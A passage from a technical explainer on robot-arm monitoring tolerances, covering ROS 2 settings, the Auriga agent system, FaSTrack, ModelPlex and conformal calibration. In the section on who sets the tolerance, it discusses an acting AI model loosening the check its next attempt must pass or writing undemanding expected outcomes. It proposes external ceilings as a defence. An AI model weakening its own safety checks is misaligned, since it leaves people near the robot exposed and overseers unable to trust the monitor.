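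The stiff arm can press with 100 N while only 5 mm from its commanded position, so a 10 mm tolerance raises no alarm. Keeping the force below 30 N would require a tolerance of 1.5 mm, which would cause constant false alarms on a robot whose ordinary movements need 6.6 mm. Such a robot needs a force sensor or a softer controller for delicate contact.

The force can also keep rising after the alarm. If the cup is stuck on the rim, the commanded position moves another 8 mm during the 40 ms reaction time. This brings the displacement to 18 mm and the force to 36 N for the soft arm and 360 N for the stiff one. The formula leaves out the initial impact and assumes that the stiffness stays constant and the motors don't reach their limits.

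A tolerance on prediction error does not necessarily limit force. If the model correctly predicts that the gripper will press against a surface, the prediction error stays small however hard the gripper presses. Wen and Wang acknowledge that their checks do not bound contact forces. For contact between robots and people, standards set the limits (see "Tolerances set by standards and regulators").

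### Different tolerances for different stages

An arm high above the table has little to hit, so its tolerance can be wide. Near an obstacle, the tolerance has to be smaller, and often the arm has to move more slowly too. If a part enters a slot with 5 mm of clearance, a measurement error of 1 mm and a tolerance of 2 mm leave 2 mm for stopping. With the same brakes and reaction time as before, the arm can move at no more than 0.04 m/s.

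The joint trajectory controller in ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, offers a simple version of this:

- The *path tolerance* limits how far each joint may stray from its commanded position during the movement.
- The *goal tolerance* limits how far each joint may be from its target at the end.
- The *goal time tolerance* limits how far the arrival may differ from the commanded time.

A separate setting defines the speed below which the controller counts the arm as stopped. According to the ROS documentation, the configured values apply when a motion request doesn't set its own.

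The sample ROS configuration allows an error of 0.05 rad along the path and 0.03 rad at the goal. If the shoulder is 800 mm from the gripper, an error in the shoulder joint alone can move the gripper 40 mm off the path or 24 mm from the goal without failing the check. Keeping the gripper within 4 mm would require a shoulder tolerance of 0.005 rad, or less if other joints can err in the same direction. The sample values are therefore far too loose for the cup, and an engineer has to calculate new ones for each arm and task.

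The time tolerance also varies widely across examples. It is 0 in the configuration above, 1 s in the code documentation of ros2_control, the part of ROS that contains the controller, and 10 s in another ROS sample. A value of 0 lets the controller wait indefinitely for the arm to reach its goal, rather than requiring it to arrive exactly on time. If the cup were stuck on the rim and the path check were off, the arm could keep pressing with no time limit. All three tolerances are 0 in the example file in ros2_control's *Details about parameters*, so that file is not a safe starting point.

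When a joint exceeds its tolerance, the controller holds its position. Developers added a test for this in August 2023, according to the ROS changelog.

### How Auriga previews and checks movements

The *Auriga Technical Report*, dated November 2026, describes a system in which a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, sets the tolerance for each movement. The model acts through a *harness*, the software that connects a model to a robot and provides its measurements, tools and checks.

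The model describes a whole sequence of actions, such as approaching an object, gripping it, lifting it and putting it down. The harness turns this into a trajectory and returns a preview before anything moves. The preview shows the gripper's planned path on the camera image, the estimated time for each part and warnings about small clearances. The model can revise the plan, accept it or skip the review.

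The default tolerances for the comparison after each movement are 10 mm and 0.15 rad, but the model can set tighter ones near contact and looser ones for travel through open space. If the error exceeds either tolerance, the robot stops the sequence and holds its pose. The harness then reports which movement failed, by how much it missed and which parts of the sequence did not run, along with a new camera image and pictures of the planned and measured paths. The model decides what to do next (see "What to do when the tolerance is exceeded").

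In one run, a robot was plugging in a charger when a short lift near the socket ended 3.27 mm from its predicted position. This exceeded the 3 mm tolerance that the model had chosen, so the robot stopped, which it would not have done under the default tolerance of 10 mm. The error was mostly vertical, but the camera images showed that the pins also needed a small sideways correction, and the robot then completed the insertion. The stop helped because it made the model check the images again, even though the reported error did not indicate the sideways correction.

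The check runs at the end of a movement, so it can detect a collision late. In another run, the robot's wrist hit the flap of a box while the robot was lowering a toy car. By the time the check ran, the arm had pushed the box across the table and ended 82 mm from its target height. A real arm with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m would push with about 164 N at that distance, unless its motors reached their limits first.

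As with the slipped cup, the position check can miss a dropped object. While swapping two blocks, Auriga's robot dropped one onto the table but still finished the movement within tolerance. The loss was evident from the gripper's opening, which had shrunk to zero, and from the new camera image.

### What the stop contributes

Auriga's main results come from RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Its success rate averaged 57.7% across 6,300 runs, compared with 22.5% for the same model with the benchmark's reference harness. On RoboCasa365, Auriga succeeded in 73.2% of 250 runs. That benchmark gave the model live results from the task-success tests, so the model could often learn that a step had failed without the tolerance check.

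Auriga did worst on RoboDojo's precision tasks, where tight tolerances matter most. Its success rate on them was 38.5%, compared with 76.0% for GO-3 Nano Preview, which combines an agent with a learned policy. Auriga plugged in the charger in 20.7% of attempts.

The *Auriga Technical Report* includes experiments that remove one part of the system at a time. Each comparison uses 50 simulated cases, but the set of tasks differs between some of the rows:

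| Part removed | Successes with the full system | Successes without the part |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after an exceedance | 36 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Clearance estimates in the preview | 36 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Preview | 42 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Tools for measuring 3D positions | 46 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Removing the stop led to only two fewer successes, a difference that could easily be chance. The average score, which gives credit for partial success, fell from 79.8 to 75.1. Without the stop, the sequence continued after about 46 movements that exceeded their tolerance. Most of these deviations must have been harmless, repairable later or part of runs that would have failed anyway. The larger losses in the other rows suggest that Auriga's performance depends more on measuring the scene and checking plans before movement than on stopping afterwards.

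Another experiment found a much larger benefit from reviewing plans and receiving reports, but it may greatly overstate that benefit. The full system succeeded in all 30 cases, compared with 20 when programs could move the robot without either. However, the full system averaged only about 69% on the same ten tasks in the main evaluation, which suggests that the 30 cases were unusually favourable to it. That average is close to the 20 out of 30 achieved without reviews or reports.

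All of these tests were run in simulation, which pauses while the model computes its response. An average run took 18.8 minutes of real time and 47.5 calls to the model, or about 24 s per call. On a real conveyor moving at 0.3 m/s, an object would travel about 7 m in that time. A real arm that held its pose after hitting something might also keep pressing on it until the model replied. In Wen and Wang's towel task on a real robot, a single planning call took 3 to 6 minutes, and they limit their system to slow tasks for this reason.

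Real arms are also less repeatable. If an arm's ordinary movements need a tolerance of 6.6 mm, a 3 mm tolerance like the one in the charger example could stop many healthy movements. This may be less of a problem for Auriga's kind of check, because the error at the end of a movement is often smaller than the peak error during it.

### Who should set the tolerance

The acting model has the best information about what a task needs. For example, a charger's pins must line up with a socket, but moving the charger across the table needs no such precision. With a fixed tolerance of 3 mm, the check would interrupt harmless trips, while with 10 mm it would have missed the charger's error. Programmers could set separate tolerances for every task, but then the robot would have no suitable values for a task they hadn't foreseen.

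Auriga lets its model choose a new tolerance after a stop, which is risky because the model can loosen the check its next attempt has to pass. The model can't undo the stop, but if it raises the tolerance to 5 mm after a 3.27 mm error, the same error will pass next time. The experiments compare stopping with not stopping, so they don't show how often the model loosens its tolerance.

A model may set too loose a tolerance without any deception, because a looser tolerance causes fewer stops and each stop uses up some of a limited number of model calls. A mistake can have the same effect. If the model overestimates a socket's width, it may choose both a bad target and a tolerance too loose to reveal the error.

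Wen and Wang set the limits outside the planning model. The model can propose changes to the simulated scene, such as a thinner slice of bread, but the harness first replays the latest movement and rejects a change if any error in the replay grows by more than a fixed tolerance. In one run, it rejected a new bread thickness for this reason and later accepted another that explained why the grasp had failed. But the planning model still writes the expected outcome of each action chunk, so it could make a test easier to pass by writing an undemanding one.

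Wang and colleagues also test outcomes against a condition that the acting model never sees, and their harness calls a separate evaluator to run this test after every manipulation. The model therefore can't skip the test or tailor its actions to the condition's wording, but it also can't use the exact condition to plan more carefully.

An external ceiling would combine the two approaches. The model would propose a tolerance, and separate software would accept any value up to the limit from the stopping calculation. For the cup at 0.2 m/s, the model could set 2 mm but not 10 mm. To use 10 mm, it would have to slow the arm to 0.15 m/s, where that tolerance is safe. The software should reject an excessive value and report the limit to the model instead of silently reducing the value. It should also warn the model about a value below the arm's ordinary variation, which would only cause false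 alarms.

It makes sense to let the model tighten a tolerance when a movement needs more precision, but not to let it exceed the ceiling when a movement needs little, because a lower need for precision doesn't shorten the arm's braking distance.

The clearance used to set the ceiling should come from a sensor, a map or a person whose information the model can't change. Auriga estimates clearance from obstacles that the model declares, so if the model omitted the basket, the ceiling would be far too high. For deliberate contact, such as pushing a plug into a socket, there is no clearance to measure, so the ceiling should come from the permitted force and the arm's stiffness. If the plug can withstand 40 N and the stiffness is 20,000 N/m, the gripper may be at most 2 mm from its commanded position, including any distance the command advances before the arm reacts.

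## Certifying a tolerance by proof

Recordings show how far healthy runs have strayed, but the next run may stray further. A proof can give a distance that no run will exceed as long as certain assumptions hold. The tolerance is then *certified*, meaning that a proof, statistics or an authority backs it under stated assumptions.

For the cup, the growth bound from "Measuring divergence over time" supports such a claim. Suppose that

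- the cup starts within 1 mm of its predicted position;
- disturbances push it off course at no more than 2 mm/s;
- no command or reading arrives later than the model assumes;
- the model describes the rest of the arm's motion correctly;
- every reading is within 3 mm of the true position.

Then at every time $t$ during the descent,

$$\|x_{\text{measured}}(t) - x_{\text{predicted}}(t)\| \le \rho(t) + 3\text{ mm}$$

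where $\rho(t)$ is the bound on the true error. The states within $\rho(t)$ of the predicted trajectory form a *tube* around it. When the cup reaches the rim after 1.4 s, $\rho$ is 10 mm, so the certified tolerance at that moment is 13 mm. If the assumptions hold, the cup clears the rim by at least 15 mm.

A measured error of 14 mm would prove that at least one assumption is false. The arm may have met a stronger disturbance than assumed, or a sensor may be less accurate than its specification, and the proof doesn't show which. An error below 13 mm is much weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, since a strong disturbance may cancel a starting error.

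Once the deviation exceeds the tolerance, the guarantee also no longer holds, just when the robot needs it. By then the cup could be 16 mm off course, and it could travel another 18 mm before the arm stops, which is too far. A certified tolerance must therefore still be within the ceiling from the stopping calculation, which is 4 mm at full speed. Slowing down raises that ceiling but also makes this particular bound larger. At 0.125 m/s, the stopping calculation would allow 13 mm, but the cup would take 2.2 s to reach the rim, by which time $\rho$ would be 26 mm.

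Including the controller's corrections, which this bound ignores, can produce a tube that stays the same width however long the movement lasts.

### FaSTrack and the worst-case chase

*FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) computes such a tube with two models of the same vehicle. The *planning model* is simple enough for quick planning. In the paper's car example, it moves at a constant speed and can change its turning rate instantly. The more realistic *tracking model* needs time to accelerate and turn, and disturbances affect its motion. The vehicle plans a path with the planning model and then tries to follow that path.

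To find the largest possible tracking error, the software treats the two models as opponents in a chase. The planning model tries to get away, the disturbances help it, and the tracking model tries to keep up. If $r$ is the state of the tracking model relative to the planning model, and $l(r)$ is the tracking error in that state, the outcome of the chase is

$$V(r) = \sup_{\text{plan, disturbance}}\;\inf_{\text{control}}\;\max_{t}\; l(r(t))$$

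$V(r)$ is the largest error that will occur from $r$ if both sides play perfectly. The tube consists of the states where $V$ has its lowest value. A vehicle that starts inside the tube can always stay inside if it uses the controller from the solution whenever it nears the edge. Elsewhere it may use any controller. If the planning model can outrun the tracking model, no tube of constant width exists, so the software computes one that widens with time.

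The bound covers every path the planner might choose because it assumes the planner is trying to escape, although a real planner isn't. The software can therefore compute the bound before the vehicle has detected any obstacles. During the drive, it enlarges each obstacle by the width of the tube, shrinks the goal by the same amount, and plans as if tracking were perfect.

The car's planning model travels 0.1 units per second, and the tube extends 0.065 units from it. Computing the tube took about 23 hours on a grid of about 55 million states. The car has five state variables, which Chen and colleagues describe as the most the method can handle directly. In simulation, the car's error stayed below 0.05 while the safety controller was active, but the disturbances were random rather than chosen to increase its error. In a harder test, a simulated drone's error stayed below the bound of 0.9 m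 in wind that always blew in the worst direction.

Enlarging the walls by the 0.9 m bound on each side of an opening closes any gap narrower than 1.8 m, so the drone could never plan a path through an ordinary doorway, even if it would fit. The published value of 0.3 for the drone's squared error would imply a smaller bound of about 0.55 m, but that would also close the doorway.

### Reachability-based trajectory design

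Kousik and colleagues object that this approach can make the tube excessively wide, because it allows the planner to do anything, and that the numerical solution may be smaller than the true bound. The second objection is more serious for certification, because a computed tube that is even slightly too narrow doesn't prove anything.

Their alternative, reachability-based trajectory design, lets the robot choose only from a family of trajectories that a few numbers $k$ describe. For each direction $j$, a function $g_j$ limits how fast the tracking error can grow on a given trajectory:

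$$|x_{\text{robot},j}(t) - x_{\text{planned},j}(t)| \le \int_0^t g_j(s,k)\,ds$$

If $g$ is 20 mm/s for a gentle curve and 80 mm/s for a sharp one, the error after 0.5 s is at most 10 mm for the gentle curve and 40 mm for the sharp one. The robot can then take the gentle curve through a gap that would be too narrow for the sharp one. FaSTrack would give both curves the same tube.

Before the drive, the software computes the robot's *forward reachable set*, which contains everywhere the robot could go while following any trajectory in the family. During the drive, the software uses this set to rule out every value of $k$ that could make the robot hit an obstacle, then picks from the rest. Every trajectory ends with braking to a stop, so if the software finds no safe new plan in time, the robot brakes as already planned.

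This also reduces the free space the robot can use, so it may stop in front of a gap it could have passed. In the tests by Kousik and colleagues, the Segway still reached 1.25 m/s and the rover 1.5 m/s among randomly placed boxes, without a collision in dozens of real demonstrations.

In *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments*, Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues (2019) extend the method to moving obstacles. They assume that the robot's true position stays within a fixed distance of the position its detailed model predicts, that $g$ is correct, and that the predicted obstacle regions contain every obstacle within sensor range at every moment. The guarantee does not rule out all collisions, because a stationary robot counts as not at fault even if something drives into it.

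Vaskov and colleagues leave the computation of $g$ to other methods. FaSTrack similarly takes the size of the disturbances as given. If either value is too small, the proof is still mathematically valid but doesn't apply to the robot.

### Fitting the disturbances to recordings

A model is *reachset conformant* if its reachable set contains everything the real robot can do. Lützow and Althoff (2024) explain in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* that a safety proof about the model applies to the robot exactly when this condition holds. To meet it, engineers record the robot and enlarge the disturbances in the model until every recorded trajectory fits inside the reachable set. An optimiser keeps the set as small as possible, since a needlessly large one would make the tolerance useless.

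Suppose recorded descents deviate from the model by up to 0.3 mm after one reading, 1.0 mm after five and 2.4 mm after ten. If the model allows a disturbance of $a$ per reading and a measurement error of $b$, its reachable set extends $ka + b$ to either side after $k$ readings. With no measurement error, $a$ has to be 0.3 mm to cover the first reading, and the set reaches 3 mm after ten. Allowing a measurement error of 0.1 mm reduces $a$ to 0.23 mm, and the set reaches 2.4 mm after ten readings.

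In *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) applied this to a real six-joint Schunk arm. They recorded 33 minutes and 20 seconds of motion at 250 readings a second and treated almost every reading as the start of a new test, which gave 497,880 tests per joint. These tests overlap heavily, so they provide far less evidence than the same number of independent tests would.

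The researchers fitted six models to the same recordings. The simplest left out delays and the software that estimates joint speed, and it needed an unexplained acceleration of up to 2.20 rad/s² to cover the data for joint 1. The most detailed model included both and needed only 0.76 rad/s².

All six models enclosed the recordings, but they weren't equally safe to use. When Liu and colleagues designed a new controller using the models that left out delay, it corrected errors so aggressively that the real arm became unstable. The recordings came from a gentler controller and had never shown this behaviour. Conformance also carries over only proofs about which states the robot can reach, not proofs of stability. The researchers therefore recorded the arm again after each redesign and checked whether the new data still fitted the model, which it did for the most detailed one.

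Lützow and Althoff point out that a finite set of recordings can show that a model doesn't conform but can't prove that it does. If every recording used an empty gripper, the disturbances estimated from them may be too small for a full one. Variation between runs causes the same problem. For a small car, *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) found that disturbances estimated from a single run were too small to cover others, and it used a probabilistic bound instead ("Certifying a tolerance from recorded runs"). The certificate therefore has an empirical premise even when every later step is a proof, so there is good reason to keep comparing predictions with measurements after the robot goes into service.

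### ModelPlex

ModelPlex makes this continuing comparison part of the proof. It starts with a model of the controller and the physics, and a proof that the model never reaches an unsafe state. It uses these to derive a condition that tests whether the model could have gone from one state to the next. ModelPlex does the difficult logic in advance, so the robot only has to evaluate some arithmetic after each control step.

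Suppose a wheeled robot moves towards a box at $v$ = 0.2 m/s, its acceleration never exceeds $A$ = 0.5 m/s², and each control step lasts $T$ = 0.1 s. The furthest it can advance in one step is

$$vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 = 20 + 2.5 = 22.5\text{ mm}$$

and its speed afterwards is at most $v + AT$ = 0.25 m/s. Measurement errors require some slack. If each position reading can be wrong by 0.5 mm, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 1 mm. An error of 5 mm/s in the measured speed adds another 0.5 mm, which brings the limit to 24 mm.

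The limit is useful because of the safety proof behind it. Suppose the robot can brake at $b$ = 2 m/s², and its controller may accelerate only if enough room would remain to stop after the step:

$$\text{distance to the box} \ge vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2b} = 22.5 + 15.6 = 38.1\text{ mm}$$

Otherwise it must brake. By checking one step of each kind, an engineer can prove that the robot always has room to stop. Imperfect sensors require slack here too, because the rule has to hold for every true position and speed that the readings allow. Ignoring that slack, three cases show what the monitor can guarantee:

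| Situation at 0.2 m/s | Result of the check | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mm from the box, the robot advances 22 mm and reaches 0.24 m/s | The motion fits the model | It needs 14.4 mm to stop and has 18 mm |
| 35 mm from the box, the policy requests acceleration | The command breaks the rule | The robot brakes instead and stops within 10 mm |
| 40 mm from the box, on an unexpected slope, the robot advances 28 mm and reaches 0.36 m/s | The motion doesn't fit the model | It needs 32.4 mm to stop and has 12 mm |

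Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that if the state before a step was safe and the motion fits the model, the state after the step is safe too. Future motion will also be safe as long as it continues to fit the model. Motion that fits the model doesn't prove that the model is correct, because a robot on a slight slope may still advance less than 22.5 mm.

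The software can replace a forbidden command before it reaches the motors. The replacement, such as braking, needs its own proof that the model allows it in that state.

Unexpected motion is harder to handle because it has already happened by the time the monitor detects it. Mitsch and Platzer show that the fallback would have kept the robot safe if it had started at the beginning of the step, but the monitor can't detect the slope until the end, so the designer has to leave extra room. If the robot had to be at least 61 mm from the box before it could accelerate, it could stop before hitting the box despite this fault, assuming that the brakes still worked as modelled on the slope. How the robot should switch to a fallback is a separate design problem (see "What to do when the tolerance is exceeded").

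Checking only pairs of successive readings can also miss slow drift. With a sensor error of $\Delta$, the true value can drift by up to $2\Delta(n+1)$ over $n$ steps without any pair failing the check. For the robot's position sensor, this is 11 mm in ten steps. The paper's monitor therefore keeps a running range of possible true values. Suppose a vehicle should be moving at a constant speed, and a sensor accurate to 0.1 m/s returns 0.58, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.66 m/s. No two successive readings differ by more than 0.2 m/s, so every pair passes. But the first three readings are consistent only with speeds between 0.52 and 0.55 m/s, and the fourth requires at least 0.56 m/s. No constant speed fits all four, so the monitor raises an alarm.

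The proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), another tool, VeriPhy, resolves this mismatch by turning the conditions into executable programs with their own proof of correctness. Practical evidence is more limited. Mitsch and Platzer generated monitors for five systems, including aircraft, trains and a ground robot, and tested three of them in simulation.

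### Contact, cloth and learned policies

One objection to all these methods is that they need bounds nobody can supply for the tasks that interest people most. Contact changes speeds almost instantly, a towel's shape is hard to describe with a list of coordinates, and a VLA policy may respond unpredictably to a new image. Supporters can reply that a safety proof needs only the *physical envelope*, meaning how fast the robot can move, how hard it can brake and how strongly its surroundings can push it. How well this reply works depends on whether the difficulty comes from contact, the deformable object or the policy.

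*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) offers encouraging evidence for contact from a real arm that repeatedly struck a wooden board. The model has one set of equations for free motion and another for contact, each with its own disturbances. It also allows an error in the state when it switches between them, so it doesn't need a smooth transition.

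They fitted the model to ten recordings, five at 0.1 m/s and five at 0.2 m/s. Its reachable sets enclosed every measurement from 15 further runs at three speeds in between. At 0.25 m/s, the impact tilted the robot's mounting, and the measurements fell outside the sets. After they added just one recording at that speed, the sets enclosed the other runs at 0.25 m/s and those at 0.225 m/s.

The wider coverage made the force predictions much less precise. The allowance for error in the contact force rose from 154 N to 240 N in either direction, which makes it hard to prove that the force stays below the 300 N limit the researchers use as an example. A version of the original model tuned for force had an allowance of only 89 N. The experiment also used a flat, rigid board at a known height, which is an easier case than a cup that may either land on a rim or just miss it.

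Cloth allows a narrower kind of proof. The robot's designers can treat a towel as an unknown force on the gripper and prove that the gripper stays in its tube as long as that force remains below, say, 5 N. A wet towel that weighs 1 kg pulls with about 10 N, so it may push the gripper out of its tube, which would correctly show that the assumption was false. The proof covers only the gripper, so the towel could still slide off the table or fold the wrong way while the gripper follows its path.

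The reply works best for learned policies, because none of these proofs requires the policy to make good decisions. FaSTrack accepts any planner that respects the limits of its planning model, so a VLA policy could choose the path if software enforced those limits. ModelPlex can check each command from a neural network and replace unsafe ones. But Liu's experience with the Schunk arm is a warning, because a new policy may move the arm in ways the recordings never covered.

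*To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) uses conformance to screen control problems before anyone trains a policy with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). It compares each recorded state with the model's prediction from the previous state and builds the set of disturbances from the differences. On a simple drone benchmark, the method correctly attributed the extra lift near the ground almost entirely to vertical speed. The result bounds the physical disturbances that a later policy would have to handle, but it doesn't prove anything about the policy itself.

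Learned perception is a larger problem than learned control. If the vision network overlooks a glass on the table, the arm can stay within 1 mm of its predicted path, satisfy every condition in the proof, and still knock the glass over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that a monitor is valid only if the software correctly translates physical and neural states into the events that the monitor checks. The paper, a research agenda, suggests that foundation models could draft monitoring rules from written requirements, with formal verification alongside. A monitor with correct rules can still miss a hazard that the vision network doesn't detect.

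## Certifying a tolerance from recorded runs

A proof requires a known limit on the disturbances, which may not be available for a crumpled towel or a new policy. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that doesn't need one. It uses recorded runs directly to set a tolerance that only a small share of later runs will exceed, whatever the model or the shape of the error distribution. This guarantee requires later runs to resemble the recorded ones.

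### From sorted runs to a tolerance

For the cup, the usual version, *split conformal prediction*, has five steps:

1. Train the prediction model, then leave it unchanged.
2. Record $n$ further descents that played no part in the training. A model fits its own training runs unusually well, so their errors would be too small.
3. Give each descent one score, its peak divergence.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
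5. Choose an acceptable exceedance rate $\alpha$ and take the score with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the tolerance, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 99 descents and $\alpha$ = 0.05, the tolerance is the 95th smallest score, say 5.8 mm. If the next descent resembles the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks in the combined list. It exceeds the tolerance only if it ranks among the five largest, so the chance is at most 5%.

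A tolerance of 5.8 mm is above the 4 mm ceiling from the stopping calculation. Slowing the arm to 0.18 m/s would raise the ceiling to 6.7 mm, but the engineer would have to record descents at the new speed, because the errors may depend on speed.

The "+1" in the formula accounts for the new run and matters when there are few recordings. With 20 runs, the formula gives the 20th-lowest score, which a new run has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding, or 4.8%. The uncorrected 95% quantile is the 19th-lowest score, which doubles the chance to 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected quantile and therefore treats its error rate as approximate.

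If the rank is larger than $n$, no finite tolerance has the guarantee. A 5% limit therefore needs at least 19 runs, and a 0.1% limit needs at least 999.

### What the 5% averages over

The 5% is an average over the sets of runs the engineer might have recorded. One set may contain unusually smooth descents, which makes the tolerance too small. With 99 independent runs, the true exceedance rate of the tolerance falls between 2% and 9% for nine sets out of ten. It is above 5% for about 44% of sets, and an engineer with only one set can't tell whether it is one of them.

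A higher rank gives more certainty. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a binomial count to find a threshold that is valid for most individual calibration sets. With 99 runs, taking the 98th score instead of the 95th gives at least 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 5%. The smallest usable sets are also about three times as large:

| Limit on exceedances | Runs needed, on average over sets | Runs needed for 95% confidence in one set |
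|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The rate also averages over different kinds of runs. Suppose 90% of descents are made with an ordinary cup, and 1% of those exceed the tolerance. If the other 10% are made with a tall cup, 41% of them could exceed the tolerance without breaking the overall 5% limit.

All of this requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the same scores is equally probable. Independent runs under fixed conditions are exchangeable. Runs recorded while a motor warms up may not be, because the scores tend to rise during the session and the next score will probably be among the highest. The confidence figures require the stronger assumption that runs are independent and come from the same distribution.

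### Why each run gets only one score

Neighbouring readings within a run share much of their error, so they are not exchangeable. Setting a separate tolerance for each reading also lets false alarms add up. In the earlier example, 200 independent checks, each with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, would flag about 18% of healthy descents.

An engineer could divide the 5% false-alarm allowance equally among the 200 checks, giving each 0.025%. This *union bound* works even if the errors are related, but it would require at least 3,999 runs. Scoring each run by its peak error requires only 19, because if the peak is within tolerance, no reading in that run can trigger an alarm.

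*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) compares two ways of setting thresholds for FIPER, a system that raises an alarm when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain at the same time. Thresholds based on whole-run peaks flagged 59% of failures and 13% of successful runs. Thresholds set separately for each time step flagged 92% of failures but also 35% of successful runs, and they carry no guarantee for a whole run.

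Even the 13% is well above the average target of 5.5% across the settings tested. The researchers altered some test scenes to provoke failures, and the guarantee doesn't cover those scenes. They also trained and calibrated one of the scores on the same recordings, although they note that the proof requires separate sets. They had only 10 recordings for each of two real tasks, too few to support a limit below 1 in 11, or 9.1%.

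A single score per run still allows a tolerance that changes with time. In CheckVLA, Liu and colleagues subtract the usual risk at each moment from the run's risk, divide by the usual spread at that moment, and take the peak as the run's score. Suppose the cup's error is usually 1 mm with a spread of 0.5 mm early in the descent, and 3 mm with a spread of 1 mm near the end. If calibration allows three spreads above the usual error, the tolerance is 2.5 mm early on and 6 mm near the end.

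*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) estimates the usual profile from one group of successful runs and sets the width of the tolerance from another. CheckVLA's changing threshold did better than a hand-tuned constant one. It raised false alarms in 4.8% of successful runs, compared with 7.1% for the constant threshold, and its timely detection rate was 77.9%, compared with 71.5%.

### Limits on divergence and limits on false alarms

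The same sorting procedure can support two different guarantees, depending on which runs the engineer scores.

*Calibration on model error* uses the distance between the predicted and measured trajectories in every run, including failed runs. It bounds how often the robot will deviate from its predicted trajectory by more than the tolerance. A planner can use this bound to decide how much clearance to leave.

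*Calibration on successful runs* limits how often a monitor will interrupt a run that would have succeeded. CheckVLA has this guarantee only for the first alarm in a run, because after the robot changes its plan, the rest of the run may no longer resemble the recordings.

Confusing a limit on false alarms with a limit on how far the cup may stray can be dangerous. If an engineer discards every descent in which something knocked the cup into the rim, they can still use the remaining scores to limit false alarms, but not to limit how far the cup may stray, because the discarded descents probably had the largest errors.

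Neither guarantee limits the share of failures that the monitor misses. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that conformal prediction is valid whatever score the designer chooses. A monitor that gave every run a random score would therefore meet a 5% false-alarm limit but detect only about 5% of failures.

CheckVLA's 77.9% detection rate is therefore a measurement that depends on the failures in the test. Among failures that arose without a deliberate disturbance, the monitor detected 70.4% in time. Using 100 calibration runs instead of 400 lowered detection of the deliberate disturbances to 74.1% and raised the false alarm rate to 5.4%.

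A limit on missed failures would require recordings of failures. With 19 of them, a threshold just below their lowest score would miss at most 5% of later failures on average, if the later failures were exchangeable with the recorded ones. But if 2% of descents fail, collecting 19 failures takes about 950 descents, and the next failure may be of a new kind. Römer and colleagues avoided failure data because producing failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and because so many different failures are possible.

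### When a planner chooses the trajectory

Suppose a robot can reach the basket by ten routes. The model predicts nine of them accurately but underestimates the drift on the tenth, a short route past an obstacle. If the engineer records routes at random, only one recording in ten will show the problem. A planner that looks for the shortest safe route may choose the tenth every time, because the model wrongly predicts that it is safe. The planner's runs are then not exchangeable with the recorded ones, even though the robot hasn't changed.

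The tolerance also affects which routes the planner picks. When the planner has to leave more room around obstacles, it may pick routes that were rare in the recordings.

Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, solve this by giving one score to each planning problem instead of each run. A problem consists of a starting point, a goal, a time limit and a set of obstacles. Its score is the largest deviation over every plan that would work according to the model:

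$$R = \sup_{\text{feasible plans}}\;\max_t\;\|x(t)-\hat{x}(t)\|$$

Here $x$ is the true state and $\hat{x}$ is the predicted one. As in FaSTrack, the planner enlarges the obstacles and shrinks the goal, in this case by the calibrated tolerance. Every plan that satisfies these stricter limits also satisfies the original ones, so the score already covers it. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how the planner chooses among these plans.

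Nobody can execute every feasible plan, so Natraj and colleagues generated 10 plans per problem with a randomised planner and ran those. The worst of the 10 may be much better than the worst feasible plan, so the guarantee is only approximate.

They tested the method on a simulated car and a simulated drone, each in a square area with five round obstacles. The car moved 5% to 20% slower than its model predicted. The drone had a learned model and met random disturbances. For each version of the car and for the drone, they used 100 problems for calibration and 100 more for testing.

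With a target success rate of 30%, about 80% of the drone's plans reached the goal without a collision. With a target of 90%, all of them did, compared with about 55% of plans made by assuming the model was accurate. The car also exceeded its targets. These tests show that the method corrects for an inaccurate model in simulation, but none of them were run on hardware.

The success rates count only problems for which the planner found a plan, and it found plans for fewer problems as the target rose. This also affects the guarantee. If the planner finds plans for 80% of problems, a 10% chance of failure over all problems could mean that 12.5% of the plans it returns fail. The 90% is an average, like the 5% for the cup. If a fifth of the problems have crowded scenes, the method could reach 90% by succeeding in every open scene and only half of the crowded ones.

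### Learned policies and controllers

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) certify a learned policy instead of a planner's choice. Their method, ReCORS, trains the policy together with a model of the robot. ReCORS predicts the state at each future step, adds a calibrated margin for error, and checks whether the resulting region contains any unsafe state.

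ReCORS uses either a union bound or the peak of a weighted error to cover all the steps at once. The two gave nearly the same limits in most of the seven simulated settings, although the weighted peak was meant to give tighter ones. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, ReCORS could certify a high chance of safety for at least 50 steps, while none of the five earlier methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20.

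The certified chance of safety has a fairly low ceiling. The researchers calibrated on 1,000 trajectories with $\alpha$ = 0.1 and tested 2,000 more starting states. Even if all 2,000 passed, their formula would give

$$(1 - 0.030) \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.83$$

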